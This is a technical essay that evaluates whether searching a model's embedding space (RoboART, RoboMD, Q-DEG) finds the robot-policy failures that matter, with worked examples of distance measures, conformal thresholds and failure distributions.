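# Whether searching a model's embedding space finds the failures that matter

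## What an embedding search is and which failures matter

Red-teaming a machine-learning model means looking for the conditions under which it fails before they turn up in use. These are mostly prompts for a chatbot and physical conditions for a robot, such as the positions of objects, the lighting and the height of the table. Some red-teaming methods vary these conditions and run the model to see what happens. Others use an embedding, a numerical map of inputs that a neural network produces, to choose which conditions to test or to predict the outcome without a test. Using an embedding takes much less effort than running a robot, but it is less clear that it finds the failures people most need to know about. Most of the relevant research concerns robot control, driving and image recognition.

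An experiment with a robot arm shows why someone would want the map. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes an arm trained at Google DeepMind to grasp objects on a table, using more than 3,000 demonstrations with blocks, plush toys, small cans and artificial fruit in varied positions. Under ordinary conditions, the arm succeeded about 65% of the time. Its success rate stayed roughly the same when a person stood closer to the table than in training, but in a separate test it fell to about 10% when the table was a few centimetres off its usual height. One could reasonably have expected the person to cause more trouble, since the arm had practised on objects all over the table and a small change in height seems like more of the same variation.

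The drop has a plausible explanation in hindsight, because a new height shifts every object relative to the overhead camera, but we could have found a plausible explanation for the person too. The 55-point drop is also far too large to be due to chance. The 65% comes from 30 trials, which gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and the 10% comes from at least 20.

To find this out, the team tested one setting of each of twelve changes on two versions of the arm's control software, which took more than 500 attempts on real hardware. Ten table heights, ten light levels and ten object positions would make 1,000 combinations, which would take 20,000 attempts at 20 each. Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) add in *RoboMD* that physical trials can endanger the robot and the people around it. Simulation removes the danger, but rare failures still take many trials to find. In *Diffusion-Based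 Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) used plain random sampling to measure how often a controller for a simulated lunar lander missed its pad. It missed about 6 times in 10 million, and measuring this took two billion simulated landings and 520 days of sampling time.

### Embeddings and distance

The target is the model whose failures a red team is looking for. In robotics, the target is usually a policy, a function that takes in what the robot observes and returns an action. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, in simulation or on hardware.

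A neural-network policy first turns the camera image, often together with an instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, into a list of numbers called an embedding. It then computes the action from that list. Inputs that the network treats as alike tend to get similar embeddings. Real embeddings are long (one of the two grasping policies uses 512 numbers), but the arithmetic is the same with two numbers.

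A common measure of how far apart two lists u and v lie is cosine distance, which compares their directions and ignores their lengths:

distance(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine distance between two lists is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Suppose photograph A, of a block on a table, becomes (4, 3), and photograph B, of the same block slightly to the left, becomes (3, 4). Multiplying matching numbers and adding gives 4×3 + 3×4 = 24. Each list has length √(16 + 9) = 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/(5×5) = 0.04. Photograph C, of the same scene as A under blue light, becomes (−3, 4). The same sum for A and C is −12 + 12 = 0, so their distance is 1. In this example, the network's embedding changes much less when the block moves slightly than when the light turns blue.

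That is fine if the same grasp works for A and B. Now suppose B shows a lower table instead of a shifted block, and the distance is still 0.04. The arm should reach further down for B, but it will probably do much the same as it does for A. A blind spot is a difference like this one, which calls for different behaviour but barely changes the target's embedding. Blind spots are the obvious worry about any method that searches a model's own embedding space for that model's errors.

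### Whose embedding, and what it is for

"Embedding search" covers quite different methods, and results for one may not carry over to another. The methods differ in which network made the embedding and what the embedding is used for.

The embedding can come from the target itself or from another network. A policy embedding comes from inside the target, usually from just before it chooses an action. It reflects how the target represents a scene, including what the target misses, and reading it requires access to the target's internals. An external embedding comes from another network, such as CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. It may capture differences between scenes that the target misses, but it may also capture differences that don't affect the target, and it misses some things itself.

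An image generator works in the opposite direction from an embedding model, turning the numbers that specify a point in its latent space into an image. This makes the latent space useful for creating tests, because every point yields an image, whereas a point in an ordinary embedding space does not come with one. Detect, the method in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026), makes fine-grained changes to an image through the latent space of the StyleGAN image generator, and separates the features that should influence the target model's answer from the spurious ones.

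An embedding can be used to propose conditions to test, to predict whether the target will fail under them, or to sort the failures found so that the search does not keep returning the same one. A bad embedding causes very different problems in each use. When used to propose conditions, it wastes rollouts and leaves regions unvisited. When used to predict failures, it reports failures that never happen and misses conditions that do cause failures. When used to sort failures, it merges two different ones or counts one twice, but the failures themselves did occur.

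RoboART, the method that Majumdar and colleagues tested on the grasping arm, uses the policy embedding to judge test cases. Q-DEG, which Zhao, Chen and colleagues present in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026), uses the embedding only to sort them. It tests policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into actions. An optimiser proposes the test cases, and Q-DEG judges them by running the policy in simulation.

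RoboMD is harder to classify because its embedding is external, in that none of its networks belongs to the target, but is trained on the target's successes and failures. Sagar and colleagues start with rollouts of the target labelled by outcome. They pass the images through a vision network and a text description through CLIP, then train a further layer to place rollouts with the same outcome close together and rollouts with different outcomes far apart. A second learning system searches this embedding for failures. It assigns each point it reaches the outcome of the nearest labelled rollout, so the search doesn't require running the robot. Because the labels come from the target, the embedding can reflect a weakness of the target, but only if someone has already tried something similar.

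| Method | Source of the embedding | Job of the embedding | What decides that the target fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboART | The target policy | Judge | Distance from ordinary inputs |
| Q-DEG | The target policy | Sort | Rollouts in a simulator |
| RoboMD | Other networks, fitted to the target's labelled rollouts | Propose and judge | Outcome of the nearest labelled rollout |
| Detect | An image generator | Propose | The target's response to the generated image |

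Red-teaming can also work without an embedding. Direct perturbation changes the object, the scene or the simulator settings and then runs the target. Q-DEG is mostly direct perturbation with an embedding added, so the embedding may not be responsible for what the method finds.

### Four tests of a failure

A search can easily return more failures than a team can fix. A failure is worth fixing if it recurs outside the search that found it, comes from a valid input for the task, is frequent or severe in use, and differs from known failures.

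A failure that matters has to recur, because chance alone can fill a list of failures. Suppose a search runs four rollouts per condition, as Q-DEG does, and the policy's true failure rate is 35% in every condition, like the grasping arm's on an ordinary day. At least three of the four rollouts will then fail by chance in about one condition in eight. Across 400 conditions, about 50 will look like discoveries, and most of those will look ordinary when rerun. A search makes this worse than a plain survey would, because it keeps the worst-looking results. If the search took place in a simulator or on edited photographs, the failure also has to recur on the physical robot.

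A failure is valid only if the target could reasonably have been expected to succeed. An image edit that turns the lighting blue may also make a red block look purple, and then the instruction "pick up the red block" has no right answer. Embedding spaces also contain points that match no scene. Sagar and colleagues acknowledge that the space their system explores includes physically impossible variations.

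How often a failure will occur in use also affects whether it matters. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, complain that testers tend to ignore the operational profile, a statistical description of how people will use the software, and so spend effort on failures that are unrealistic or that hardly anyone will meet. The complaint is fair, but rarity alone doesn't make a failure unimportant. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes an adaptive cruise control system whose failures involved complicated motion by the car in front, which ordinary sampling would rarely produce. An engineer should want to know about such a failure if it ends in a collision at speed, but probably not if it only delays a brake light slightly.

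Simple optimisers are bad at finding distinct failures. Delecki and colleagues note that they tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most extreme or the most likely one. They illustrate this with a toy problem that has two equally probable failure regions, which are mirror images of each other. A search that stays in one region misses half of the failure probability, however many examples it collects there. Whether two failures count as distinct is partly a choice. Delecki and colleagues also test a balancing pendulum that can fall to the left or to the right, and they count these as two failure modes, though a single repair might well fix both.

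### The failure distribution

The part of these tests that concerns frequency has an exact form in safety validation, an older field that covers aircraft, cars and other software-controlled machines. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification looks for any disturbance that makes the system break a safety requirement. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the most probable such disturbance. Failure probability estimation estimates how often the system will fail overall. Unlike falsification, the last two require a model p(x) of how likely each disturbance x is in the real environment. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues that MIT Press scheduled for November 2026, also covers falsification and failure probability estimation within one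 framework.

With p(x) in hand, the failure distribution describes how failures are spread over conditions when the conditions occur as often as they do in use:

p(x | failure) = p(x) · P(failure | x) / P(failure)

The denominator is the overall failure rate, which is the sum of p(x) · P(failure | x) over all conditions. It is the same for every x, so people often leave it out and write

p(x | failure) ∝ p(x) · P(failure | x)

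where ∝ means "is proportional to". In the survey's version x pins down every source of chance, so P(failure | x) is either 0 or 1. If x is only a table height, the same x can end in success on one attempt and failure on the next, and the probability lies somewhere in between. Severity fits in as one more factor: multiplying each term by the harm that the failure does gives the spread of harm instead of the spread of failures.

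For the grasping arm, P(failure | x) is about 0.35 in ordinary conditions and about 0.9 at the new table height. The number of failed grasps each condition causes also depends on how often it occurs, so the new height causes none in a workshop where nobody moves the table.

A search that maximises P(failure | x) ignores p(x), how often condition x occurs, so it favours conditions where failure is nearly certain, whether they come up every day or never. If q(x) is how often the search tries condition x, the failures it collects follow q(x) · P(failure | x). This matches the failure distribution only if q is proportional to p wherever the target can fail. A search is worth running because its q differs from p, concentrating on conditions likely to cause failure. So if a third of the failures it finds involve lighting, that reflects where the search looked as much as how the robot behaves. The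 search may also never report a condition that occurs all day and causes failure one time in twenty.

A standard correction is importance sampling, which weights each failure by p(x)/q(x). The resulting estimate of the failure rate is unbiased if q is above zero wherever a failure can occur under p (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*). The tester also has to be able to compute both p(x) and q(x), and for a robot in a home kitchen p(x) is the difficult one. Corso and colleagues suggest building it from expert knowledge or from data, but no one records details such as how often a kitchen table is three centimetres too low.

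Neither Q-DEG nor RoboMD uses this weighting. Q-DEG's score counts every region of its map equally, however rarely a robot would meet the conditions there. Sagar and colleagues write that their search system "learns to encode the failure distribution", but the reward they train it with has no term for how often a condition occurs. The reward depends on labelled rollouts, and they chose the variations in those rollouts partly because such variations often expose weaknesses. Their system is better described as learning where failure is likely if the condition arises.

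Such a map is still useful. Corso and colleagues recommend falsification for discovering unknown failure modes, and p(x) doesn't matter for that purpose. An estimate of p(x) can also be badly wrong, or become outdated when the robot moves to a new building. But P(failure | x) for a given table height stays the same as long as the policy and the rest of the scene don't change.

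## Predicting failure from distance in an embedding

P(failure | x) is how often the target fails under condition x, and measuring it directly means creating x and running the robot. RoboART and RoboMD try to avoid most of those runs by predicting failure from distance in an embedding. RoboART uses the distance from ordinary scenes, and RoboMD uses the distance to scenes whose outcomes are known.

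### How RoboART makes a prediction

With RoboART, a person first lists changes that might cause trouble, such as blue lighting or a trash can next to the objects. The software ranks these changes but can't add new ones. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that a later version could work in rounds, adding changes similar to those it predicts will cause the most trouble.

The next step was to get pictures of each changed scene without physically setting it up. The team took camera images from the first moment of ordinary training episodes that they had held out when training the policy. Imagen 3, Google's image generator, edited each image according to a written instruction. It produced four candidates at a time, and a vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, either picked the best one or rejected all four. The team gave this model a shortened instruction, because with the full one it rejected many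 acceptable edits.

Some changes are awkward to describe to an image editor. For the table height, the editor changed the colour of the mat on the table, and the team then enlarged the part of the image showing the table. These images combine two changes, so a large distance could come from either.

The policy turns each edited image into an embedding, together with the positions of the robot's joints and a marker for the object to grasp. RoboART compares this embedding with those of ordinary training images. The anomaly score s(o) of an observation o is its average cosine distance to the k most similar ordinary observations o₁, …, oₖ:

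s(o) = (1/k) · Σᵢ distance(φ(o), φ(oᵢ))

Here φ(o) is the policy's embedding of o. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, if photograph A is the only ordinary image, B (the shifted block) scores 0.04 and C (the blue light) scores 1.

RoboART then needs a threshold τ above which a score counts as an anomaly. The arm fails on about 35% of ordinary attempts, so RoboART sets τ to flag about 35% of held-out ordinary images as anomalies too. This is a much lower threshold than most alarms use, since ordinary inputs rarely set those off. The exact value of τ comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds with a guaranteed error rate. With n held-out images and an ordinary success rate R, τ is the ⌈(n + 1)R⌉-th lowest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 70 images and R = 0.65, 71 × 0.65 = 46.15, which rounds up to 47, so τ is the 47th lowest score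 and 23 of the 70 images are above it.

The prediction for each change is then

predicted success rate = 1 − anomaly rate

where the anomaly rate is the share of edited images that score above τ. If 90 of 100 edited images score above τ, the predicted success rate is 1 − 0.90 = 10%. If 35 of them do, it is 65%, the same as on an ordinary day.

The conformal guarantee is only that a new ordinary image has at most a 35% chance of scoring above τ. It doesn't establish that the arm fails on those images, even under ordinary conditions. The anomaly rate and the failure rate could match even if the arm dropped a toy in a typical-looking scene and succeeded in an odd-looking one. Majumdar and colleagues treat the step from anomaly rate to failure rate as a hypothesis, which they tested on hardware.

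### The hardware trials

The team trained two diffusion policies on the same demonstrations. A diffusion policy produces a movement by starting from random numbers and removing the noise step by step. The hybrid policy has a second mode, in which it picks a point for the arm to reach and a conventional motion planner works out the route. The plain policy's embedding has 515 × 513 numbers (about 264,000), compared with 512 for the hybrid's.

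The twelve changes were red, green and blue lighting, red, green and blue table backgrounds, four distracting objects (a black trash can, a white trash can, a laptop and a candle), a person near the table, and the new table height. For each change, RoboART made its prediction from 100 edited images, and the team ran each policy at least 20 times on the real arm.

| | Hybrid policy | Plain diffusion policy |
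|---|---|---|
| Average error, edited images | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error, real images | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Rank correlation, real images | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The average error is the typical gap between the predicted and measured success rates, so 0.10 means 10 percentage points. The rank correlation compares the predicted and measured orders of the twelve changes, from most to least harmful. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

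Majumdar and colleagues describe the errors with edited images as roughly within the noise of 20 trials. That seems right for the hybrid policy but not for the plain one. Even if every prediction were exactly right, the success rate measured over 20 trials would differ from a true rate of 50% by about 9 percentage points on average, and by less if the true rate were close to 0% or 100%. The hybrid policy's error of 0.10 is therefore about as low as this experiment could show, while the plain policy's error of 0.19 is about twice what noise would produce.

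RoboART's ranking of the changes is probably the more useful result. It correctly predicted that the hybrid policy would perform well with objects and people, less well with new colours and lighting, and badly with the new table height. It was also right that blue light and the table height would harm the plain policy's performance more than the hybrid's. But the twelve changes fall into a few families, and a method could get a high correlation by ranking the families correctly and ordering the changes within each family at random. Majumdar and colleagues don't compare RoboART with an engineer's guesses or with an external embedding such as CLIP's, so we don't know how much the policy's own embedding contributed.

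The results also depend on two settings, the number of neighbours k and the number of ordinary images to compare with. The team scored 15 combinations for the hybrid policy against the hardware results. The average error ranged from 0.10 to 0.23, and the headline figure is the 0.10 from the best combination. Someone with a new robot would have to choose the settings without hardware results, so 0.10 is probably a little optimistic, though ten of the 15 combinations had an error of 0.14 or less. For the plain policy, the error stayed between 0.19 and 0.25 across 24 combinations, but the rank correlation fell to 0.17 in one of them.

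Majumdar and colleagues also ran the same distance calculation on real images from the start of the hardware trials, instead of edited ones. For the hybrid policy, the error doubled from 0.10 to 0.20, even though real images have no editing flaws and should have worked better. They point out that they had only about 20 real images per change, a fifth of the number of edited ones, which makes the anomaly rate noisier. This explains some of the increase but probably not all of it, since noise in 20 images and 20 attempts together would produce an average error of about 0.13 at most. The editing flaws may have cancelled some of the errors in the distance measure, in which case the 0.10 was partly luck.

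The real-image result for the plain policy, 0.21, isn't a true forecast, because the team changed the threshold after seeing how the detector behaved under the changed conditions. The usual threshold flagged most of the images from the changed scenes, so they recalculated it as if the policy's ordinary success rate were 80% instead of 65%. With 70 held-out images, this moves the threshold, τ, from the 47th-lowest score to the 57th.

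### Choosing new training data

A team could use these predictions to decide where to collect more demonstrations. Majumdar and colleagues took the three changes under which the hybrid policy was predicted to do worst: blue lighting, the new table height and the blue background. They collected about an hour of demonstrations (roughly 100) under each, and continued training the policy on a mixture of 80% old data and 20% new. Its success rate rose two- to sevenfold under those three changes, and two- to fivefold under the other lighting and background colours, for which they had collected no new demonstrations.

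This is a large improvement, but it is hard to say how much of it came from the predictions, because the team didn't collect the same amount of data under three other changes for comparison. The gains under the other colours make that missing comparison more important. If demonstrations under blue light help under red light, demonstrations under red light might have helped under blue.

A follow-up that shares an author with RoboART includes a relevant comparison. Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, gave a simulated robot 100 extra demonstrations on each of five tasks and tried several ways of dividing them among changes such as lighting, camera position and table height. Dividing them equally gave an average success rate of 55.4%. Spending all of them on the change with the lowest measured success rate gave 58.5%. So even measuring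 which change was worst, which is what RoboART tries to predict, was worth only about three points. (RoboART's team spread their new data over the worst three changes, which may work better.)

Zha and colleagues' method reached 66.9%. They trained the policy several times with different amounts of data for a given change, fitted a curve to the resulting success rates, and collected the extra demonstrations for the changes whose curves were still rising fastest. A policy can do badly under some change and still gain little from more examples of it. They also tried building the curves from similarity in the policy's embedding, which requires no robot trials, and report that these curves guided data collection almost as well as those built from real success rates. This is encouraging for embedding distance, though a measure can show where data will help without predicting failure rates well.

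### When distance and failure come apart

Some robots use the same kind of distance to detect anomalies while they work. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes a robot that reaches for a door handle and treats a camera image as an anomaly if it is too far from the nearest image from normal runs. The embedding comes from a separate network trained on unlabeled images. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) does something similar for vision-language-action models (VLAs), the instruction-following policies that Q-DEG tests. It takes the embedding from the policy's last layer and uses Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal data vary little.

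On real-world tasks, this simple distance worked about as well on average as two alternatives that train an extra network to recognise unusual inputs, so a more complex measure of how unusual a scene is may not improve RoboART much. The simple distance took 70 minutes to prepare, compared with 153 and 183 minutes for the alternatives.

The larger problem is that unusual scenes are not necessarily the ones where the arm fails. The grasping arm copes with a person beside the table, which is unusual, but fails in about a third of ordinary scenes. Sagar and colleagues make this objection to anomaly detectors in general. To support it, they tested two small image networks on frames from successful and failed attempts at three tasks. One network caught 39%, 7% and 8% of the failures. The other flagged successes more often than failures on all three tasks. Neither network used the policy's embedding,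 though, so these results are stronger evidence against small image detectors than against RoboART.

Some failures also have causes that the image doesn't show. If someone replaces a can with a heavier one that looks the same, the embedding doesn't change, so RoboART would predict the ordinary success rate even if the gripper could no longer lift the can. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using simulation for such cases. The same problem occurs when a change is visible but the policy doesn't detect it.

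RoboART also uses only the first image of each attempt, so an object slipping halfway through the lift doesn't affect the prediction unless something in that image already looked unusual. Majumdar and colleagues propose using images from several moments, but then someone would have to edit the whole sequence convincingly.

The image editor can cause errors in the other direction. When Imagen 3 changes the lighting, the shadows stay where they were. It also edits the overhead and wrist images separately, so a trash can may have a different shape in each. A policy trained on real camera pairs has never seen such a mismatch, and its embedding might move for that reason alone. RoboART would then predict a failure that a real trash can wouldn't cause.

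One way to separate the unusual from the dangerous is to bring in examples of failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) includes comparison methods, taken from an earlier failure detector called SAFE, that compute two distances for each moment of a robot's attempt:

score = distance to past successes − distance to past failures

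A scene that lies far from both gets a score near zero, so it no longer counts as a failure just because it is unfamiliar. However, someone has to collect failures first. RoboMD also requires this, and it uses the failures to shape the embedding itself.

### How RoboMD builds and searches its embedding

RoboMD also depends on a human-written list of variations. Sagar and colleagues suggest drawing it from past robot failures and from engineers' knowledge and worries. For a simulated arm that lifts a cube, they used 21 variations: four cube colours, four table colours, three cube sizes, two table sizes, four robot colours and four lighting conditions.

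Each labelled rollout under such a variation has an image and a short description of the change, such as "Change the can color to red". A vision transformer already trained on a large collection of photographs encodes the image, and CLIP's text network encodes the description. A smaller network then combines the two encodings into an embedding of 512 numbers.

Part of the training uses a contrastive loss, a quantity that training tries to make small by moving some examples together and others apart. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between rollouts i and j, each pair adds

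- dᵢⱼ if both succeeded or both failed
- max(0, m − dᵢⱼ) if one succeeded and the other failed

where m is a margin that the designers choose. Suppose m = 1. Two failures at a distance of 0.3 add 0.3 to the loss, so training pulls them closer. A success and a failure at the same distance add 0.7, so training pushes them apart until they are at least 1 apart and add nothing.

This loss depends only on the outcome, so it pulls a failure under red light towards a failure with a small cube as strongly as towards another failure under red light. The embedding can distinguish causes of failure only if something else separates them, and presumably the image and text features partly do this. Sagar and colleagues did find that the embedding varies sensibly along one physical scale. When they dimmed a red light over five demonstrations, the distance from the first demonstration rose each time, from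 0 to 0.22, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.67. The largest jump, from 0.22 to 0.55, came between the last failure and the first success.

The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The agent sees an image of the scene and chooses a point in the embedding. Its reward is

- C_failure if the target fails
- −C_success × t if the target succeeds

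where the two C's are constants and t is the length of the rollout. The agent therefore earns a reward for finding a failure and pays a penalty for a success, with a larger penalty for a longer rollout.

The outcome comes from the nearest labelled rollout rather than a new run. In a slide presentation, Sagar and colleagues give the example of a robot that picks up groceries. If the agent's point is closest to the embedding of a bottle of Fanta, the stored Fanta rollout determines the reward.

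However long the agent explores in this way, it gets no new information about the robot. The nearest-example rule divides the embedding into patches, one around each labelled example, and assigns that example's outcome to every point in its patch. The embedding includes physically impossible points because an arbitrary list of 512 numbers may not correspond to any possible image and description. If the agent finds a "failure" at such a point, it has only found the nearest failure already recorded. Any prediction about an untested condition depends on where the trained networks place that condition among the labelled examples.

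After training, the agent assigns a probability density to every point, and RoboMD predicts that one condition is more failure-prone than another if its density is higher. This density is not quite a failure probability. If two conditions both make the target fail every time, the agent gets no extra reward for choosing them equally often, so it might settle on one. Sagar and colleagues reduce this problem by using the PPO algorithm, which spread its choices over the 21 variations more evenly than the two alternatives they tried.

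The 2026 version of their paper, *Uncovering Robot Vulnerabilities through Semantic Potential Fields*, also presents three theorems. They concern how efficiently the agent searches inside the embedding, and they don't show that the embedding matches the world:

- The first treats the embedding as a potential, a score whose changes the agent receives as extra reward, and argues that this leaves the best search strategy unchanged. The proof uses the 512-number embedding itself as the potential, although the theory it relies on requires a single number.
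- The second says that the agent can locate the boundary between success and failure with a manageable number of trials. It assumes that the predicted failure probabilities are already calibrated, meaning that conditions with a predicted failure rate of 70% really do cause failure 70% of the time.
- The third says that learning finishes sooner if the embedding gives the agent a smaller initial error and a smaller approximation error, but it assumes both of those advantages.

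The calibration assumption matters most in deciding whether to trust the method. If the labelled examples are unrepresentative, or the embedding puts a new condition in the wrong place, the agent may efficiently find a boundary that is wrong.

### How well RoboMD predicts

Sagar and colleagues tested RoboMD on 21 variations it hadn't seen in training, for four simulated tasks, each with a different target policy. Its accuracy was 61% for moving a can, 68% for placing a square part, 74% for threading and 80% for stacking. In their main benchmark, accuracy is how often RoboMD picks the riskier condition from a pair in which one led to failure and the other to success, so guessing would score 50%. If it means the same here, 80% is well above chance, but 61% on only 21 variations could easily be luck. Sagar and colleagues also say that accuracy declines for environments further from the known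 ones, as one would expect from a method that relies on nearby examples.

They also tried RoboMD on a real UR5e arm with four objects: bread, a red cube, a milk carton and a Sprite. The bread was not in the training data, and RoboMD ranked all four in the correct order of failure. A random order would be right one time in 24. But the other three objects were already known, and if we assume that RoboMD would order those correctly anyway, it only had to place the bread, which a guess would get right one time in four.

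According to the paper's abstract, RoboMD finds "up to 23% more unique vulnerabilities" than the best vision-language models. That number seems to come from the main benchmark, which measures the share of pairs ranked correctly, not the number of distinct failures found. On the cube-lifting task, RoboMD ranked 82.3% of pairs correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked 59.0% correctly, a difference of 23.3 percentage points. The original version of the paper gives the same 23.3% for this task and model, and describes it as "more failures".

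The comparison was also lopsided. The vision-language models were given two short videos and predicted which attempt was more likely to succeed. They had at most five examples, whereas RoboMD was trained on the target's labelled rollouts. They were also 2024 models, and current ones might do much better. A comparison between RoboMD and a method that uses the same number of rollouts without an embedding would be more useful to someone choosing a red-teaming method, but the 23% figure doesn't come from such a test.

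The fine-tuning experiment has a better comparison. Sagar and colleagues started with a cube-lifting policy that had an accuracy of 67.9% and trained it further on the three failures that RoboMD ranked highest.

| Further training | Data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 67.9% |
| RoboMD's top three failures | 1.29 GB | 92.8% |
| Three failures chosen without RoboMD | 1.29 GB | 75.4% |
| Six failures chosen without RoboMD | 2.58 GB | 64.8% |
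| All failures | 9.00 GB | 85.5% |

RoboMD's choice of three did 17 points better than another choice of three with the same amount of data. It also did better than training on everything, using about a seventh of the data. RoboART's data-collection experiment did not include this comparison.

Some of the 17 points may be due to chance. Training on six failures left the policy slightly worse than no further training, while training on five gave 81.3%. Either the choice of failures matters a great deal or results vary a lot between training runs, and a single figure for each choice isn't enough to tell which.

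The experiment also does not show whether the embedding was necessary. Sagar and colleagues had already labelled rollouts for the known variations, so an engineer could have sorted them by measured failure rate and trained on the worst three. An embedding would be more useful if it could identify the worst untested conditions, and the best evidence for that is the 61–80% accuracy on unseen variations.

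## Sorting failures by the target's own activations

Q-DEG runs the policy in every scene it proposes and counts the failures. Unlike RoboART and RoboMD, it therefore can't predict a failure that never happens, at least in the simulator. It uses the target's activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, only to decide whether two scenes are different.

### One failure of each kind

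Q-DEG is a quality-diversity method, which means it looks for the best solution of each kind rather than a single best solution overall. Mouret and Clune (2015) describe a simple version of such a method in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user picks a few features and divides their ranges into a grid of cells. The algorithm then repeatedly takes a solution from the grid, changes it at random and tests the result. It puts the new solution in the cell that matches its features only if that cell is empty or the new solution performs better than the one there.

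In red-teaming, the "best" solution is the scene in which the policy fails most. Suppose someone is testing a robot that picks up bowls, and chooses table height and lighting as the features. Partway through the search, the grid might look like this, where each number is the failure rate in the worst scene so far:

| | Bright light | Dim light |
|---|---|---|
| Usual table | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Low table | 0.75 | empty |

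The grid's score is the sum of the failure rates in its cells, 0.25 + 0.50 + 0.75 = 1.50. Another scene with a low table and bright light adds nothing if the robot fails there half the time, because that cell already holds a scene where it fails more often. A scene with a low table and dim light fills an empty cell, so it raises the score to 1.75 even if the robot fails there only one time in four. A search that only maximised failure would rank the first scene higher.

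Which failures the search keeps depends on the features that define the grid. A failure caused by a patterned tablecloth has no cell of its own in this grid, so the search might find it and then discard it for a worse failure at the same height and in the same light. *Quality Diversity* (2016), which compares several of these algorithms in simulated mazes, reports that some choices of features also make the best solutions harder to find. Q-DEG builds the grid from the policy's own embedding instead of hand-chosen features, so two scenes count as different if the policy represents them differently.

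### From a scene to a cell

A scene in Q-DEG is a list of 25 simulator settings. Zhao and colleagues focus on changes that often disrupt VLAs, such as shifts in object positions, lighting, textures and camera position. They start from the default scenes of LIBERO-Spatial, a benchmark of ten pick-and-place tasks, and an optimiser proposes new settings in batches of eight. Q-DEG repairs any invalid proposals, such as scenes where two objects overlap, before running them. The policy then attempts the task four times in each scene, and the share of failed attempts is the scene's failure rate.

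Q-DEG reads the policy embedding at the first timestep, from the last layer before the policy produces an action. The embedding has 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 numbers, depending on the VLA. One of the VLAs, π0.5, generates its actions starting from random numbers, so the same scene would give slightly different activations each time. For π0.5, Q-DEG therefore runs an extra calculation that starts from zeros and uses it only for the embedding.

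A grid over 1,024 numbers would be impractical, since even two divisions per number would give 2¹⁰²⁴ cells. Q-DEG therefore uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of embeddings varies most. It samples 32 scenes for each task, finds the two main directions, and divides the plane they span into 100 × 100 cells. These two directions capture about 50% of the variance, so scenes that differ only along other directions fall in the same cell. The 32 scenes are also close to the default one, so the directions that best separate them may separate more extreme scenes poorly.

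Q-DEG is also limited by when it reads the activations. *SAFE* (2025), which describes a failure detector that reads activations from the same part of a VLA, found that activations from failing attempts gather in one region, whatever the task. But in its example of a robot that drops a pot, the activations entered that region only once things started to go wrong. Q-DEG reads them at the first moment, before anything has gone wrong, so its grid sorts scenes by how the policy represents the starting situation. Two scenes could share a cell even if the arm misses the bowl in one and knocks it over in the other, and the same missed grasp could fill dozens of cells. Reading the activations later wouldn't obviously help, because different failures might then end up in the same region.

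### How the search moves on

Q-DEG's optimiser is a modified CMA-ES, a standard method that needs only a score for each proposal. CMA-ES draws a batch of proposals from a cloud around its current position, ranks them, and shifts and reshapes the cloud towards the best ones. *Eva-VLA* (2025) used CMA-ES without a grid to look for the worst physical conditions for VLAs.

Used in this way, CMA-ES tends to settle on one cluster of failures. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2022), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, give each cell a threshold t, and rank a scene by how far its score f exceeds the threshold of its cell. Whenever f is above t, the threshold rises:

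t ← (1 − α) t + α f

Q-DEG uses α = 0.1. Suppose a cell's threshold starts at 0 and the search keeps finding scenes there in which the policy fails three times out of four. The first scene is worth 0.75, and each later one is worth 10% less than the one before. The twelfth is worth only about 0.24, so it ranks below a scene from an untouched cell in which the policy fails one time in four. If α were 0, the thresholds would never rise. Fontaine and Nikolaidis prove that the method would then be the same as CMA-ES, provided CMA-ES restarts from scenes in the grid.

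So the embedding changes the ranking only when scenes share a cell. The main experiments allowed 3,200 rollouts, enough for 800 scenes, and the grid has 10,000 cells. If the scenes were scattered uniformly at random, only about 30 of the 800 would land in a cell that already had one. A real search clusters its scenes, so the true number is probably much higher, but for part of each run Q-DEG may rank scenes exactly as CMA-ES would. Some of its diversity may instead come from restarting around a scene from a randomly selected cell when the search stalls.

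### Four failures out of four score zero

Q-DEG's score for a scene is the policy's failure rate in it, except that a scene where all four attempts fail scores 0. This makes sense because the task may be impossible in such a scene, and because Zhao and colleagues later train the policy on its own successful attempts, which such a scene can't provide.

The rule also discards many scenes that are possible but very hard. If a scene's true failure rate is 90%, all four attempts fail with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. More generally, a scene with true failure rate p has an average score of p − p⁴, because the average failure rate over four attempts is p and the rule removes the p⁴ contributed by cases where all four fail.

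| True failure rate | Chance that all four attempts fail | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.4% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 6% | 0.44 |
| 63% | 16% | 0.47 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.43 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

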